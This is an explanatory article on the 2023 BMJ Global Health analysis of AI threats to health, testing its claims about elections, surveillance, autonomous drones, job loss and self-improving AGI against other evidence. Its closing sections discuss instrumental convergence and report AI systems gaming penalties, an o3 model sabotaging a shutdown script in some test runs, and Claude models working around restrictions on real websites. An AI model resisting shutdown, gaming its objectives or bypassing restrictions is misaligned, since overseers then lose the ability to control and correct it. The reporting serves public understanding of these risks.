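# The 2023 BMJ Global Health article on AI threats to human health and existence

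## The article, its authors and its argument

In *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues argued that artificial intelligence (AI) endangers health well beyond the hospital. The open access journal *BMJ Global Health* published the article on 9 May 2023. They worried about governments and political campaigns using AI to watch and manipulate people, weapons that choose their own targets, and mass unemployment. They also worried that a machine with general intelligence could improve itself and escape human control. They called for regulation, bans on some kinds of AI, and a halt to work on self-improving general AI until rules are in place.

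### Who wrote it, and what kind of text it is

The five authors came from global health and the peace movement. Frederik Federspiel worked at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, and David McCoy at the United Nations University's International Institute for Global Health in Kuala Lumpur. Ruth Mitchell chaired the board of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a doctors' organisation that campaigns against nuclear weapons, and Carlos Umaña, based in Costa Rica, was its co-president. Asha Asokan was an independent consultant in Washington on human rights, peace and security, so headlines that called the group "doctors" were slightly inaccurate. At least one library catalogue lists McCoy first, so the article also appears as McCoy, Federspiel and colleagues (2023).

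BMJ Group, the article's publisher, labelled its evidence "analysis" and "opinion" in the press release *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*. External reviewers had read the article, and the authors declared no funding. They collected no data and ran no experiment. Their figures, such as the count of countries with AI surveillance and the forecasts of lost jobs, come from other people's work. Reviewers of such a text can check whether the sources support the claims and whether the reasoning holds.

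Several news outlets misdescribed the article, which is an analysis piece. SBS News' *AI poses serious risks to global health and safety, doctors warn* called it "a new study". Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, also called it a study and misnamed the journal as *BMJ Open Health*. KFF Health News' *Doctors, Experts Say AI Is Threat To Humanity, Should Be Regulated* called it a letter, and Hacker (2023), in *AI risks worsening health inequalities and harming patients, experts warn*, called it "a major report". The news agency AFP correctly called it "an analysis piece" in a story that The Star ran as *Health experts 'must raise alarm on AI threats'*. The error matters because readers expect a study to report a finding and a letter to list its signatories. Federspiel and colleagues instead offered an argument, whose soundness depends on its premises and the steps between them.

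The article's timing helps to explain why so many outlets covered it. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had set Google and Microsoft racing to build similar tools into their products. In March 2023 Elon Musk and hundreds of experts had called for a pause in AI development. In early May the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. According to SBS News, he had come to think that computers could become smarter than people far sooner than he had expected. Digital Trends' *Medical health experts the latest to sound alarm over AI development* presented the article as part of this run of warnings. Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023) contrasted it with health companies' hopes for AI in diagnosis and drug discovery, and cited a Pew survey in which six in ten American adults said they would feel uncomfortable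 if their own doctor relied on AI for such tasks. Common Dreams included a response to the March letter from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had not signed it and who stressed what AI could do for medicine and energy. None of these reports quoted an outside expert on the article itself, so the volume of coverage is no evidence that the argument is sound.

### Four terms

Narrow AI is AI built for a limited range of tasks, such as recognising faces or sorting data. The British general practitioner Armitage (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, adds that such a system cannot apply what it has learned in one field to another. The BMJ Global Health article uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a theoretical machine that can learn and perform the full range of tasks that humans can, as Becker's Hospital Review's *AI may pose 'existential threat,'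 physicians warn in BMJ* reported. The line between the two is less clear than these definitions suggest. Armitage counts text generators as narrow AI, but notes that some people see systems that handle text, images and speech together as a step towards AGI.

The authors' gravest warning was about *self-improving* AGI, a term that combines two properties. "General" refers to the range of tasks a machine can do, and "self-improving" means that it can make itself or its successors more capable. A program could in principle have either property without the other, though Hacker treated the two words as synonyms. Armitage combined them on the grounds that a machine able to learn on its own and alter its own code would probably not stay at the human level for long.

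An existential threat is a threat to the survival of humanity. A pandemic that kills millions is a catastrophe, but it is existential only if it endangers the species. The authors wrote in their abstract that self-improving AGI "could pose" such a threat. BMJ Group dropped the "could" and widened the subject to "certain types and applications" of AI, including self-improving AGI. Axios went further, reporting that artificial intelligence as a whole "poses" an existential threat, on a par with nuclear weapons in the 1980s. Someone who read only the Axios version would think the authors had put hospital software in the same class as a hypothetical superhuman machine.

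The remaining term, "social determinants of health", matters most to the argument. It means the social, political and economic conditions, such as work, security and freedom, that shape how healthy people are. Federspiel and colleagues also called these conditions "upstream" determinants, because they contribute to illness before a doctor sees it. For example, software that replaces a clerk does not physically injure her, but unemployment is associated with harmful drinking, drug use, depression and a higher risk of suicide, any of which may bring her to a clinic. Federspiel and colleagues listed all of these harms in a passage that Common Dreams reprinted.

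This idea lets doctors treat elections, weapons and employment as health matters. They hardly need it for weapons, which kill and maim directly. For employment, the argument depends on one link, from lost work to ill health, which researchers have long known about. For elections, it depends on several links, each of which needs its own evidence. Faked images and targeted messages have to erode trust or set groups against each other, and that division has to turn into conflict or neglect, before people fall ill or die.

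Almost anything that changes how people live counts as a determinant of health, so showing that AI affects health does not show that the effect is large. It also does not make doctors experts on every step by which AI might affect health. For example, doctors know what unemployment does to people, but how many jobs software will take is a question for economists.

### Harms inside medicine

The authors first described the harms AI can do in the clinic, before turning to society. AI errors can injure patients, medical data can leak, and AI can widen existing inequalities, either because its makers build human prejudice into an algorithm or because hospitals offer it mainly to people who already have good care. Common Dreams quotes the passage at length, including the observation that groups who suffer discrimination are under-represented in the data developers use to build medical AI, and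 so may miss some of its benefits.

Their example was an "AI-driven" pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin. A pulse oximeter is a small clip, usually worn on the fingertip, that estimates blood oxygen by shining light into the skin. The University of Plymouth's summary of the largest study on the question gives 95 to 100% as a normal reading for most people and anything below about 90 to 92% as low. If a patient's true level is 89% but the device shows 93%, the nurse sees a reading slightly below normal but not in the low range, and the patient goes without oxygen she needs. The study found this kind of error in fingertip monitors for home use, which gave higher readings for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin.

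The oximeter is a good example of bias in medicine but a rather weak example of harm from AI. The error arises from the way skin pigment affects the device's light readings, and it occurs in ordinary fingertip devices. An AI program that takes the oximeter's reading as an input will inherit the error rather than create it. The British government was reviewing bias in medical devices at the time, as Hacker mentioned, and the reviewers dealt with optical devices such as oximeters separately from AI-assisted devices.

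Armitage gives an example that fits the authors' point better. A commercial algorithm in the American health system, which affected more than 200 million people, was meant to identify patients with complex needs who should get extra help. Its makers used past spending on patients to measure how ill they were. American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were and badly undercounted those who needed help. The bias came from the choice of what the algorithm should predict and from an unequal health system, not from an optical quirk.

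In interviews, McCoy went further than the article's passage on clinical harms. Advisory Board's *Is AI an 'existential threat to humanity'?* (2023) quotes him as saying it was "far from clear" that the benefits of AI in medicine and care outweigh the risks. He feared that clinicians would lose skills and surrender "epistemic authority" to machines, letting them determine what is true about a patient. He also doubted that data gathered for medical purposes would be used only for those purposes, and argued that without better guarantees it could feed the general collection of personal data for surveillance. Most of the article deals with harms outside the clinic.

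### The argument in four steps

The authors build their case in an order that their abstract and BMJ Group both follow:

1. People misuse narrow AI, and this harms health in three ways. Governments and political campaigns can use it to control and manipulate people. Armed forces can use it in lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which locate, select and engage human targets without human supervision. Employers can use it to make human labour unnecessary.
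2. Self-improving AGI would add a possible threat to human existence. A machine far more intelligent than people, with connections to the internet, vehicles, robots and weapons, could harm or subjugate them, whether it did so deliberately or not.
3. Regulation lags behind. AI research is growing exponentially, governments have failed to anticipate its effects on society, and the time in which they could still prevent serious harm is running out.
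4. Health professionals should therefore press for safeguards now. These include effective regulation, a ban on certain types and applications of AI, and a moratorium on self-improving AGI, meaning a halt until stated conditions are met. The case for them should rest on evidence and on the precautionary principle, the rule that serious possible harm can justify protective action before the evidence is conclusive.

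The claims about misuse do not depend on the claim about AGI. A reader who thinks AGI will never arrive can accept everything the authors wrote about surveillance, weapons and jobs, and reject only the moratorium. Similarly, a reader can find the forecasts of mass unemployment exaggerated and still fear a machine that escapes control. In both cases, however, the case for new safeguards depends on the claim that regulation lags. If existing laws and agencies already coped with these dangers, that case would fail even if the dangers were real.

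"Misuse" is an odd word for what happens to jobs, because an employer who replaces clerks with software is using the software as its makers intended. BMJ Group's broader wording fits job loss much better, since it ties the threats both to misuse and to the failure to anticipate, adapt to and regulate what AI does to society. The choice of word affects the remedy, because a law can forbid a particular weapon or a particular use of facial recognition but can hardly forbid every program that saves labour. The authors did not ask for such a ban. Hacker reports that they wanted a "radical rethink" of how people could thrive in an economy that no longer needs much human work.

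The article's call for health professionals to press governments to act assumes that doctors can move public opinion on a subject far from clinical work. As evidence, it cites International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985 for its campaign against nuclear war. Yet most physicians do not regard reducing the threat of nuclear war as part of their professional duties, according to *Why and How Should Physicians Mitigate Threats of Nuclear War?* (Lee, Kellis and colleagues, 2025), which argues that they should. Some doctors have nevertheless taken up the call on AI. *Physicians for AI Safety* (Armitage, 2026) cites the 2023 article in support of a campaign that Armitage and two other physicians founded in September 2026, and asks doctors everywhere to sign a one-sentence statement that puts severe harm from AI alongside pandemics and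 nuclear war.

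## Three ways misused AI could harm health

### Elections and persuasion

The first threat begins with AI's ability to clean, organise and analyse enormous collections of personal data, including photographs. A campaign with such a collection can sort voters by their fears or grievances and send each group the message most likely to persuade it. These messages harm health only if they change beliefs or votes and the resulting political damage then harms health.

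The article cites four elections as evidence for the first half of this chain, Kenya's in 2013 and 2017, the US presidential election in 2016 and the French one in 2017. BMJ Group described AI as having a role in the "subversion" of these votes, while Common Dreams wrote of "attempts to subvert" them. The weaker wording fits the events better. Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, worked for Donald Trump in 2016. One of its executives also boasted to undercover reporters about running Uhuru Kenyatta's two campaigns in Kenya, but the firm had a commercial reason to exaggerate its influence. When Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the first vote of 2017, it objected to how officials had transmitted the results, not to advertising. In France, hackers released emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign two days before the run-off,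 which he won with about two-thirds of the vote.

Political scientists who test whether campaign messages change votes usually find tiny effects. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Effects of Persuasive Contact in General Elections*, pooled 49 field experiments on visits, calls, mail and advertising by American campaigns. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Contact early in a campaign sometimes shifted opinions, but the shift faded before election day. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users and checked which Russian propaganda accounts had appeared in their feeds during the 2016 campaign. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and exposure had no meaningful relationship with changes in attitudes or voting. These results don't rule out a small effect that tips a very close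 race, and American evidence may not apply to Kenya, but the claim that targeted messages subverted these elections remains unproven.

Chatbots are more persuasive than leaflets. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the opinions of nearly 77,000 British adults before and after they discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions added up to 27%. The most effective instructions were to fill the argument with facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual moved opinions by less than one further percentage point. The most persuasive versions also made more false claims.

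In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tried the same thing on voters. Before the 2024 American election, more than 2,300 people talked with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

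The article warns that AI could persuade people by exploiting what it knows about each of them. Experiments have found that AI can persuade, but that personal data matters least. These experiments somewhat overstate AI's persuasive power, because participants had agreed to a conversation, whereas a real campaign must first get voters to talk. A shift of a few points on a scale also does not necessarily change a vote.

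The last part of the chain, from a damaged election to damaged health, has the least evidence. Disputed elections can lead to deaths. Kenyan police shot dead dozens of people in the unrest after the August 2017 election, but that dispute was over the vote count.

### Surveillance

Governments can also use AI to control people through surveillance rather than persuasion. A camera records a face, software matches it to other records, and officials decide whom to question or arrest. People suffer directly if the police beat or imprison them. They may also suffer indirectly if fear keeps them away from a clinic or a union meeting, although that effect is much harder to measure.

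The article's example was China's Social Credit System. According to BMJ Group's summary, the system combines facial recognition with analysis of people's financial transactions, movements, police records and social relationships. SBS News reported that the system's rewards and punishments allow Beijing to shape people's behaviour.

The Chinese government never planned a single social credit score for each citizen, according to Drinhausen and Brussee (2021) in *China’s Social Credit System in 2021*, a report for the Berlin research institute MERICS. It concentrated on digital files that record whether people and companies obey the law, and its agencies had trouble sharing even those. Brussee, in *China’s social credit system is actually quite boring*, calls the system fragmented, local and aimed mostly at businesses. The French research institute Ifri nevertheless warns that the system has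 real consequences for individuals and firms, that its sanctions can be disproportionate, and that local officials may use it to enforce norms with no basis in law.

China's domestic security platforms would illustrate this danger better than the article's example, the Social Credit System. MERICS notes that the platforms are more invasive, have advanced quickly and face far fewer limits. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) examined the app for one such platform in Xinjiang, where China has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale. The platform gathers personal data and flags people for the police to investigate, and officials send some of them to detention camps. Evidence supports each step in this short path from data to bodily harm.

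The article's other figure was that at least 75 other countries, from liberal democracies to military regimes, were expanding such systems. It appears to come from the Carnegie Endowment (2019), a Washington think tank, whose index found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. The index's country table, by the political scientist Steven Feldstein, includes China, so the number of *other* countries was 74. More seriously, the figure was out of date by 2023. Feldstein (2022) had already raised the count to 97, including 52 democracies, in *The Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*.

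Both counts show how many countries use AI surveillance, not how many use it to oppress people. A country qualifies if Feldstein found documented evidence of smart-city platforms, facial recognition or predictive policing, whether or not the police use them lawfully, and a single city counts as much as a nationwide network. In the 2019 index, 51% of advanced democracies used such tools, compared with 37% of closed autocracies, but this does not mean that democracies oppress their citizens more. Carnegie considered the quality of a country's government the best predictor of abuse. The index therefore supports the article's claim that the technology has spread widely, but not the claim that it harms health wherever it is used.

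More recent reports suggest the problem is growing. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (2026) concludes that both democracies and dictatorships use technology in ways that erode human rights, and that surveillance is expanding to control whole populations or particular groups, such as journalists. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that only 9.1% of internet users live in countries that the nonprofit Freedom House rates as free online. The United States is still rated free, but its standing has fallen, partly because federal authorities carry out mass surveillance of online activists.

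Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) recorded a sixteenth consecutive yearly decline in internet freedom. The steepest fall was in Iran, where the authorities brutally repressed a protest movement in January 2026 and later imposed the longest national internet shutdown in the survey's history. A government can do great harm by shutting down the internet without using AI, so it is hard to say how much harm AI adds.

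### Autonomous weapons

The article argued that lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which harm health directly, could be cheap to mass-produce and easy to set up to kill "at an industrial scale". Firstpost's *Threat To Humanity* reports the article's example of a million tiny drones, each with explosives, visual recognition and autonomous navigation, packed into a standard shipping container. McCoy gave SBS News a smaller example, a cargo van carrying hundreds of thousands of them.

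This scenario resembles *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 video from the Future of Life Institute in which microdrones use facial recognition to hunt people. The video had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018, according to *Drone Swarms*, a study of such weapons.

A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres and 27 tonnes, so a million drones would get 67 cubic centimetres each, somewhat more than the volume of a golf ball, and 27 grams. The Black Hornet 3, an unarmed reconnaissance helicopter, weighs about 33 grams. The article's armed drones would have to be lighter than that and still carry an explosive charge, so fitting a million in a container is at or beyond the limit of current engineering. A hundred thousand drones of 270 grams each would be far easier to build and almost as frightening.

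Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who created *Slaughterbots*, told Breaking Defense that the technology for a working prototype already existed and that the barrier was mass production. Ukraine has since shown how quickly production can grow, making roughly two million drones in 2024, though they were larger and simpler than Russell's. Choussat (2026) puts the price of a module that lets a drone pursue its target after losing its radio link at about $500. He points out that a weapon meant for massacring civilians needs very little intelligence, because it only has to recognise a human being and fly at them, without having to return or notice that someone is surrendering.

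Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, listed several defences against drones for Breaking Defense: jamming, high-powered microwaves, nets, other drones and ordinary bullets. The article's claim is probably weakest here, because a container of drones kills at an industrial scale only if most of them get through. But jamming does little against a drone that does not need a radio link, and few cities have nets or microwave weapons ready.

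Weapons that find their own targets date back to at least 1943, when an American torpedo homed in on German submarines by sound, according to a feature in Nature. Over the past decade, engineers have built systems that use AI to navigate, identify and destroy targets with little or no human help. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) wrote that armed forces were reportedly using more and more weapons that might count as autonomous, such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. Such reports are hard to confirm because an outsider can rarely tell from the wreckage whether a person or a program chose the target.

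In Ukraine a human pilot still picks the target for most small drones, and software may take over for the final approach. The closest real counterpart to the container described in the article came in June 2025, when Ukraine hid 117 drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and launched them at military airfields. Each drone had a human operator, and the targets were aircraft. However, human control does not guarantee civilians' safety. United Nations (UN) monitors found that short-range drones, mostly piloted ones, caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon. In July 2026, Choussat still described cheap drones that attack civilians by themselves as something that might arrive soon.

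No treaty on LAWS is in force, and diplomacy has moved more slowly than the technology. Governments discuss LAWS under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. According to SBS News, they failed to open treaty negotiations in 2021 and agreed only to keep talking. In 2023, Bode and colleagues described the process as stalled. Support for rules has grown since. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, and the UN Secretary-General had already asked for a binding treaty by 2026. An expert group had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to draft the elements of an agreement.

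### Job loss

The third threat is that AI could replace workers and leave them unemployed long enough to harm their health. Projections cited in the article said automation would eliminate tens to hundreds of millions of jobs over the coming decade, or by about 2033. That range is wide enough to fit very different outcomes, and it could refer to either gross or net losses. The difference matters because the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, for example, expected economic change of all kinds, including AI, to displace 92 million jobs by 2030 but create 170 million, a net gain of 78 million. The effect on health depends on how many people stay out of work and for how long, which these figures don't measure.

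Early employment data showed much smaller effects than forecast. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots might affect and linked their answers to official records. They ruled out average effects larger than 1% on earnings or hours.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found more cause for concern in American payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. The timing fits AI as the cause, but technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates had risen. Both studies use data from 2025 or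 earlier. They show that mass unemployment had not begun by then, but this is weak evidence about 2033 because AI has improved greatly since.

More recent forecasts are no less alarming. *AI Will Destabilize Jobs, the Middle Class and the Welfare State*, a 2026 opinion article from Inter Press Service, warns that AI will wipe out millions of jobs and drain the taxes that pay for hospitals. In poorer countries, however, it may be almost impossible to tell how much unemployment AI causes. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, calculates that 1.2 billion young people there will reach working age over the next decade and that only about 420 million can expect to find a job. That gap, which existed before AI replaced any workers, is roughly 800 million jobs, as large as the worst forecasts of losses to AI.

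The link from unemployment to ill health is the strongest part of the argument, but it is easy to overstate. *Losing Life and Livelihood* (Roelfs, Shor and colleagues, 2011) combined 42 studies covering more than 20 million people. At any given time, unemployed people were 63% more likely to die than comparable people in work, a hazard ratio of 1.63. Some of that gap arises because people who are sick or drink heavily lose their jobs more often. In the studies that accounted for health-related behaviour, the ratio was 24% lower, or about 1.24.

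Mass layoffs are a better test, because a company that closes a whole plant doesn't choose workers to lay off because they are sick. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) followed long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their employers cut much of their workforce. Their death rate was 50 to 100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs, and still 10 to 15% higher twenty years later. So losing a job does seem to damage health, at least for men who have held that job for a long time.

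To see what this could mean, suppose that AI puts 10 million people out of work for a full year, the low end of the authors' range. This is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose too that 3 in every 1,000 of them would have died that year anyway, a plausible rate for working-age adults in a rich country. The formula is:

extra deaths = people out of work × usual death rate × (hazard ratio − 1)

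Without the job losses, 30,000 people would die. Unemployment adds 18,900 deaths with a hazard ratio of 1.63, or 7,200 with a ratio of 1.24. Both numbers would be ten times as large for 100 million people, and half as large if everyone found a new job after six months and recovered at once. Even the smaller figure would be a serious public health problem, but both estimates depend on the hazard ratios measuring cause and effect, and on newly redundant office workers being as vulnerable as the people in those older studies.

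When unemployment rises across a whole country, however, death rates often fall. *Lives vs. Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2024) found that each extra percentage point of unemployment during the Great Recession cut American death rates by about 0.5%, partly because the air became cleaner as the economy slowed. Layoffs caused by AI would probably not bring that benefit, since factories and traffic need not slow down when software takes over office work.

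"Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence" did not treat the damage as inevitable. It welcomed an end to dull and dangerous work, but complained that hardly anyone was thinking about policies to break the link between unemployment and ill health. It also noted that automation had so far tended to move income from workers to the owners of capital, so the money to support people exists, but those owners hold it.

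The 2023 article's focus on lost jobs leaves out the people who keep theirs. Schulte, Kander and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, reviewed 216 publications on the dangers of AI to workers. Job loss and related disruption came up most often, in 120 publications, but only 40 of those were primary research. Stress and fatigue from more intense work came up in 99, of which 52 were primary research. These counts don't measure how much harm AI does, but they suggest that doctors may first see AI's effects on work in exhausted patients who still have a job.

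## Whether self-improving AI threatens human existence

The last threat the article discusses is self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI), a danger it calls "potentially all-encompassing", as quoted by Common Dreams. No such machine existed in May 2023, and nobody can yet count its victims, as they can for surveillance, weapons or unemployment. The case therefore depends on reasoning about what such a machine could do and on a survey of experts.

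### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning has four premises:

1. People are trying to build machines far more intelligent and powerful than themselves.
2. Such a machine could improve itself by learning and by changing its own code.
3. It could learn to get round the constraints in that code and start developing its own purposes.
4. With access to the internet, weapons and other digital systems, it could harm humans, deliberately or not.

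The article hedged these claims more than the headlines suggested. Wombatech's *'AI is an existential threat to humanity'*, a copy of a Daily Mail report, quotes it as saying that an AGI "could theoretically" bypass its constraints and that "there are scenarios" in which it threatens humans. An AGI might attack people, but it could also harm them without hostility by disrupting the systems or using up the resources they depend on. A machine that diverted a country's electricity to its own computers would endanger hospital patients even if its goals had nothing to do with them.

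The first premise needs little support, because several companies openly say they want to build AGI. The article presents the second and third as theoretical possibilities. The fourth combines the fact that digital systems run much of modern life with a guess about what a machine would do with access to them.

Other writers have argued for the third premise. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, sets out the standard argument before criticising what people infer from it. Its first part, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of ability can go with any goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be benevolent. The second part, instrumental convergence, is that a few subgoals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. A machine built to make paper clips would therefore have a reason to stop its owner from unplugging it, since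 it can't make paper clips while switched off.

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, also gives a real example. Programmers penalised game-playing programs for getting "killed", and the programs found complicated ways to crash the game just before they lost. Google DeepMind's list of similar failures had 83 entries when he wrote. These cases show that a machine can meet a goal in ways its makers never intended. They are weaker evidence that a machine could develop purposes of its own, because the programs were avoiding a penalty their programmers had set.

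Even if all four premises describe real possibilities, the danger could be large or tiny. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance to each of four events, assuming the earlier ones have happened: someone builds the machine, it greatly improves itself, it escapes its constraints, and it causes human extinction. The chance of all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. At 80% each, it is about 41%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how moderate disagreement about each step can lead to large disagreement about the conclusion. The calculation also covers only one route to catastrophe. Salib points out that humans might build a dangerous superintelligence without any help from AI, in which case self-improvement would not matter.

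### The survey behind the 18%

The article also cited expert opinion. Wombatech describes a poll of "members of the AI society", 18% of whom supposedly thought AGI would bring an existential catastrophe. Half reportedly expected AGI between 2040 and 2065. The news report changed the 18% to "nearly one-in-five professional AI experts".

The likely source is Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which reports a survey of four groups in 2012 and 2013. Its figure for existential catastrophe is also 18%, but this is the average probability respondents gave, not a share of people. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

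Very different groups of 100 people could produce that average:

| Answers from 100 respondents | Average probability of catastrophe | People who think catastrophe more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 18 say 100%, 82 say 0% | 18% | 18 |
| 20 say 70%, 80 say 5% | 18% | 20 |
| All 100 say 18% | 18% | 0 |

Only the first group fits the news report's claim that 18% of people believe AGI would be catastrophic. Nobody in the last group believes this, though everyone in it sees a serious risk. Müller and Bostrom reported only averages for this question, so readers can't tell from their figure how many respondents expected a catastrophe. The misreading predates the 2023 article and appears in the headline of Sophos' *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015). *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) correctly treats the 18% as an average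 chance.

The dates, 2040 to 2065, are harder to trace. Among respondents from two AGI conferences, the median year for a 50% chance of such machines was 2040, and for a 90% chance it was 2065. If the dates came from this group, they mix up two levels of confidence. They may instead combine two surveys. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among all of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, and 2065 among the robotics experts in Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). In that case, the range would fairly summarize how far expert estimates differed.

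The survey's result depends on the sample as much as on the wording. Müller and Bostrom asked about 549 people and received 170 replies, 72 of them from the AGI conferences. That group put the probability of existential catastrophe at 24% on average. The average was 8% among the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and 6% among 26 members of a Greek AI association. People who already took general AI seriously therefore raised the overall average.

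The same respondents were fairly sceptical about a sudden takeoff. Müller and Bostrom asked how long machines would take, once they could match a typical worker, to greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and 75% within 30 years. Respondents also gave good outcomes a combined probability of 52%, which the news report left out.

### Later forecasts

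Walsh suspected that AGI specialists expected AGI too soon, so he surveyed researchers from the wider field. The 200 AI researchers gave a median year of 2061 for a 50% chance of AGI, slightly earlier than the 101 robotics experts did. Readers of a news website gave 2039, close to the estimate from Müller and Bostrom's respondents. Walsh concluded that society might have more time to prepare than the public feared.

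Researchers have since brought their forecasts forward. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the team had run a year before. A forecast that changes this much in a year is a poor basis for planning, although the direction of the change is informative.

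The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the mean was 9%. At least 38% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. These numbers suggest that many AI researchers considered extinction a real possibility but few thought it likely, which is a more modest claim than the one in the press.

In a 2025 survey of 475 people, mostly researchers, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, about 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the paper clip example. Yet 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic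 risks. Prominent researchers' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI range from practically zero, by Yann LeCun, to 99%, by Roman Yampolskiy.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a different approach, in which nearly 4,000 researchers named their greatest worry about AI in their own words. Malicious use came up most often, in 10.6% of answers, and most respondents were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. This is compatible with the 5% median, because a researcher can think extinction is possible and still worry more about criminals using AI.

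Critics doubt that these surveys can predict much. OODA Loop quotes the philosopher Émile Torres as saying that such surveys "don't have a good track record", and mentions a 2012 study in which AI experts predicted no better than the public in the long run. Katja Grace, who led the survey of 2,778 researchers, does not put much weight on the exact percentage either, and finds the widespread belief in a "non-minuscule risk" more telling. That reading is reasonable, but it is less precise than the figures that get quoted, such as 18%.

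Selection bias is another problem. A reader commenting on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* points out that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become leaders in AI safety. They also have less reason to attend AGI conferences. The forecasts above also predate the AI systems of late 2026, so their dates for AGI are probably too late.

### How much AI now improves AI

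AI self-improvement is less theoretical than it was in 2023. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini language models write programs, test them and build on the best ones. AlphaEvolve sped up an important calculation in Gemini's own training by 23%, which shortened training by 1%. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. People still chose the goals, paid for the chips and decided which models to train.

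This supports a weak form of the second premise, that AI helps to make better AI. The article's argument requires a stronger form, in which self-improvement carries a machine far beyond human ability. Whether that happens depends largely on whether each round of improvement makes the next easier or harder.

Suppose the first round raises a system's ability by 10 points on some scale. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20. If each round instead adds 10% more, the total passes 150 after ten rounds and keeps accelerating. One reason gains might shrink, as AlphaEvolve's result shows, is that speeding up one part of the work leaves the other parts as slow as before. AI that could do every part of the research would remove many of those bottlenecks, but chips and the time needed for experiments would still limit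 progress, and nobody knows by how much. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes the automation of AI research as a possible accelerating factor on the way to AGI.

### Models that work around restrictions

The article's phrase "constraints in its code" doesn't fit today's language models very well. Developers shape most of a model's behaviour through training, not by writing rules into its code. They add other restrictions from outside, such as instructions, permissions and blocked websites. A model can therefore get round a restriction without rewriting itself, by finding another way to finish a task.

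Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested in 2025 whether AI models would allow themselves to be shut down. It gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems, warned that the computer would shut down partway through and told the model to allow it. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown program. The situation was artificial, and the model may simply have learned in training that finishing problems earns a reward.

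In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. US government agencies ran some of these websites. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

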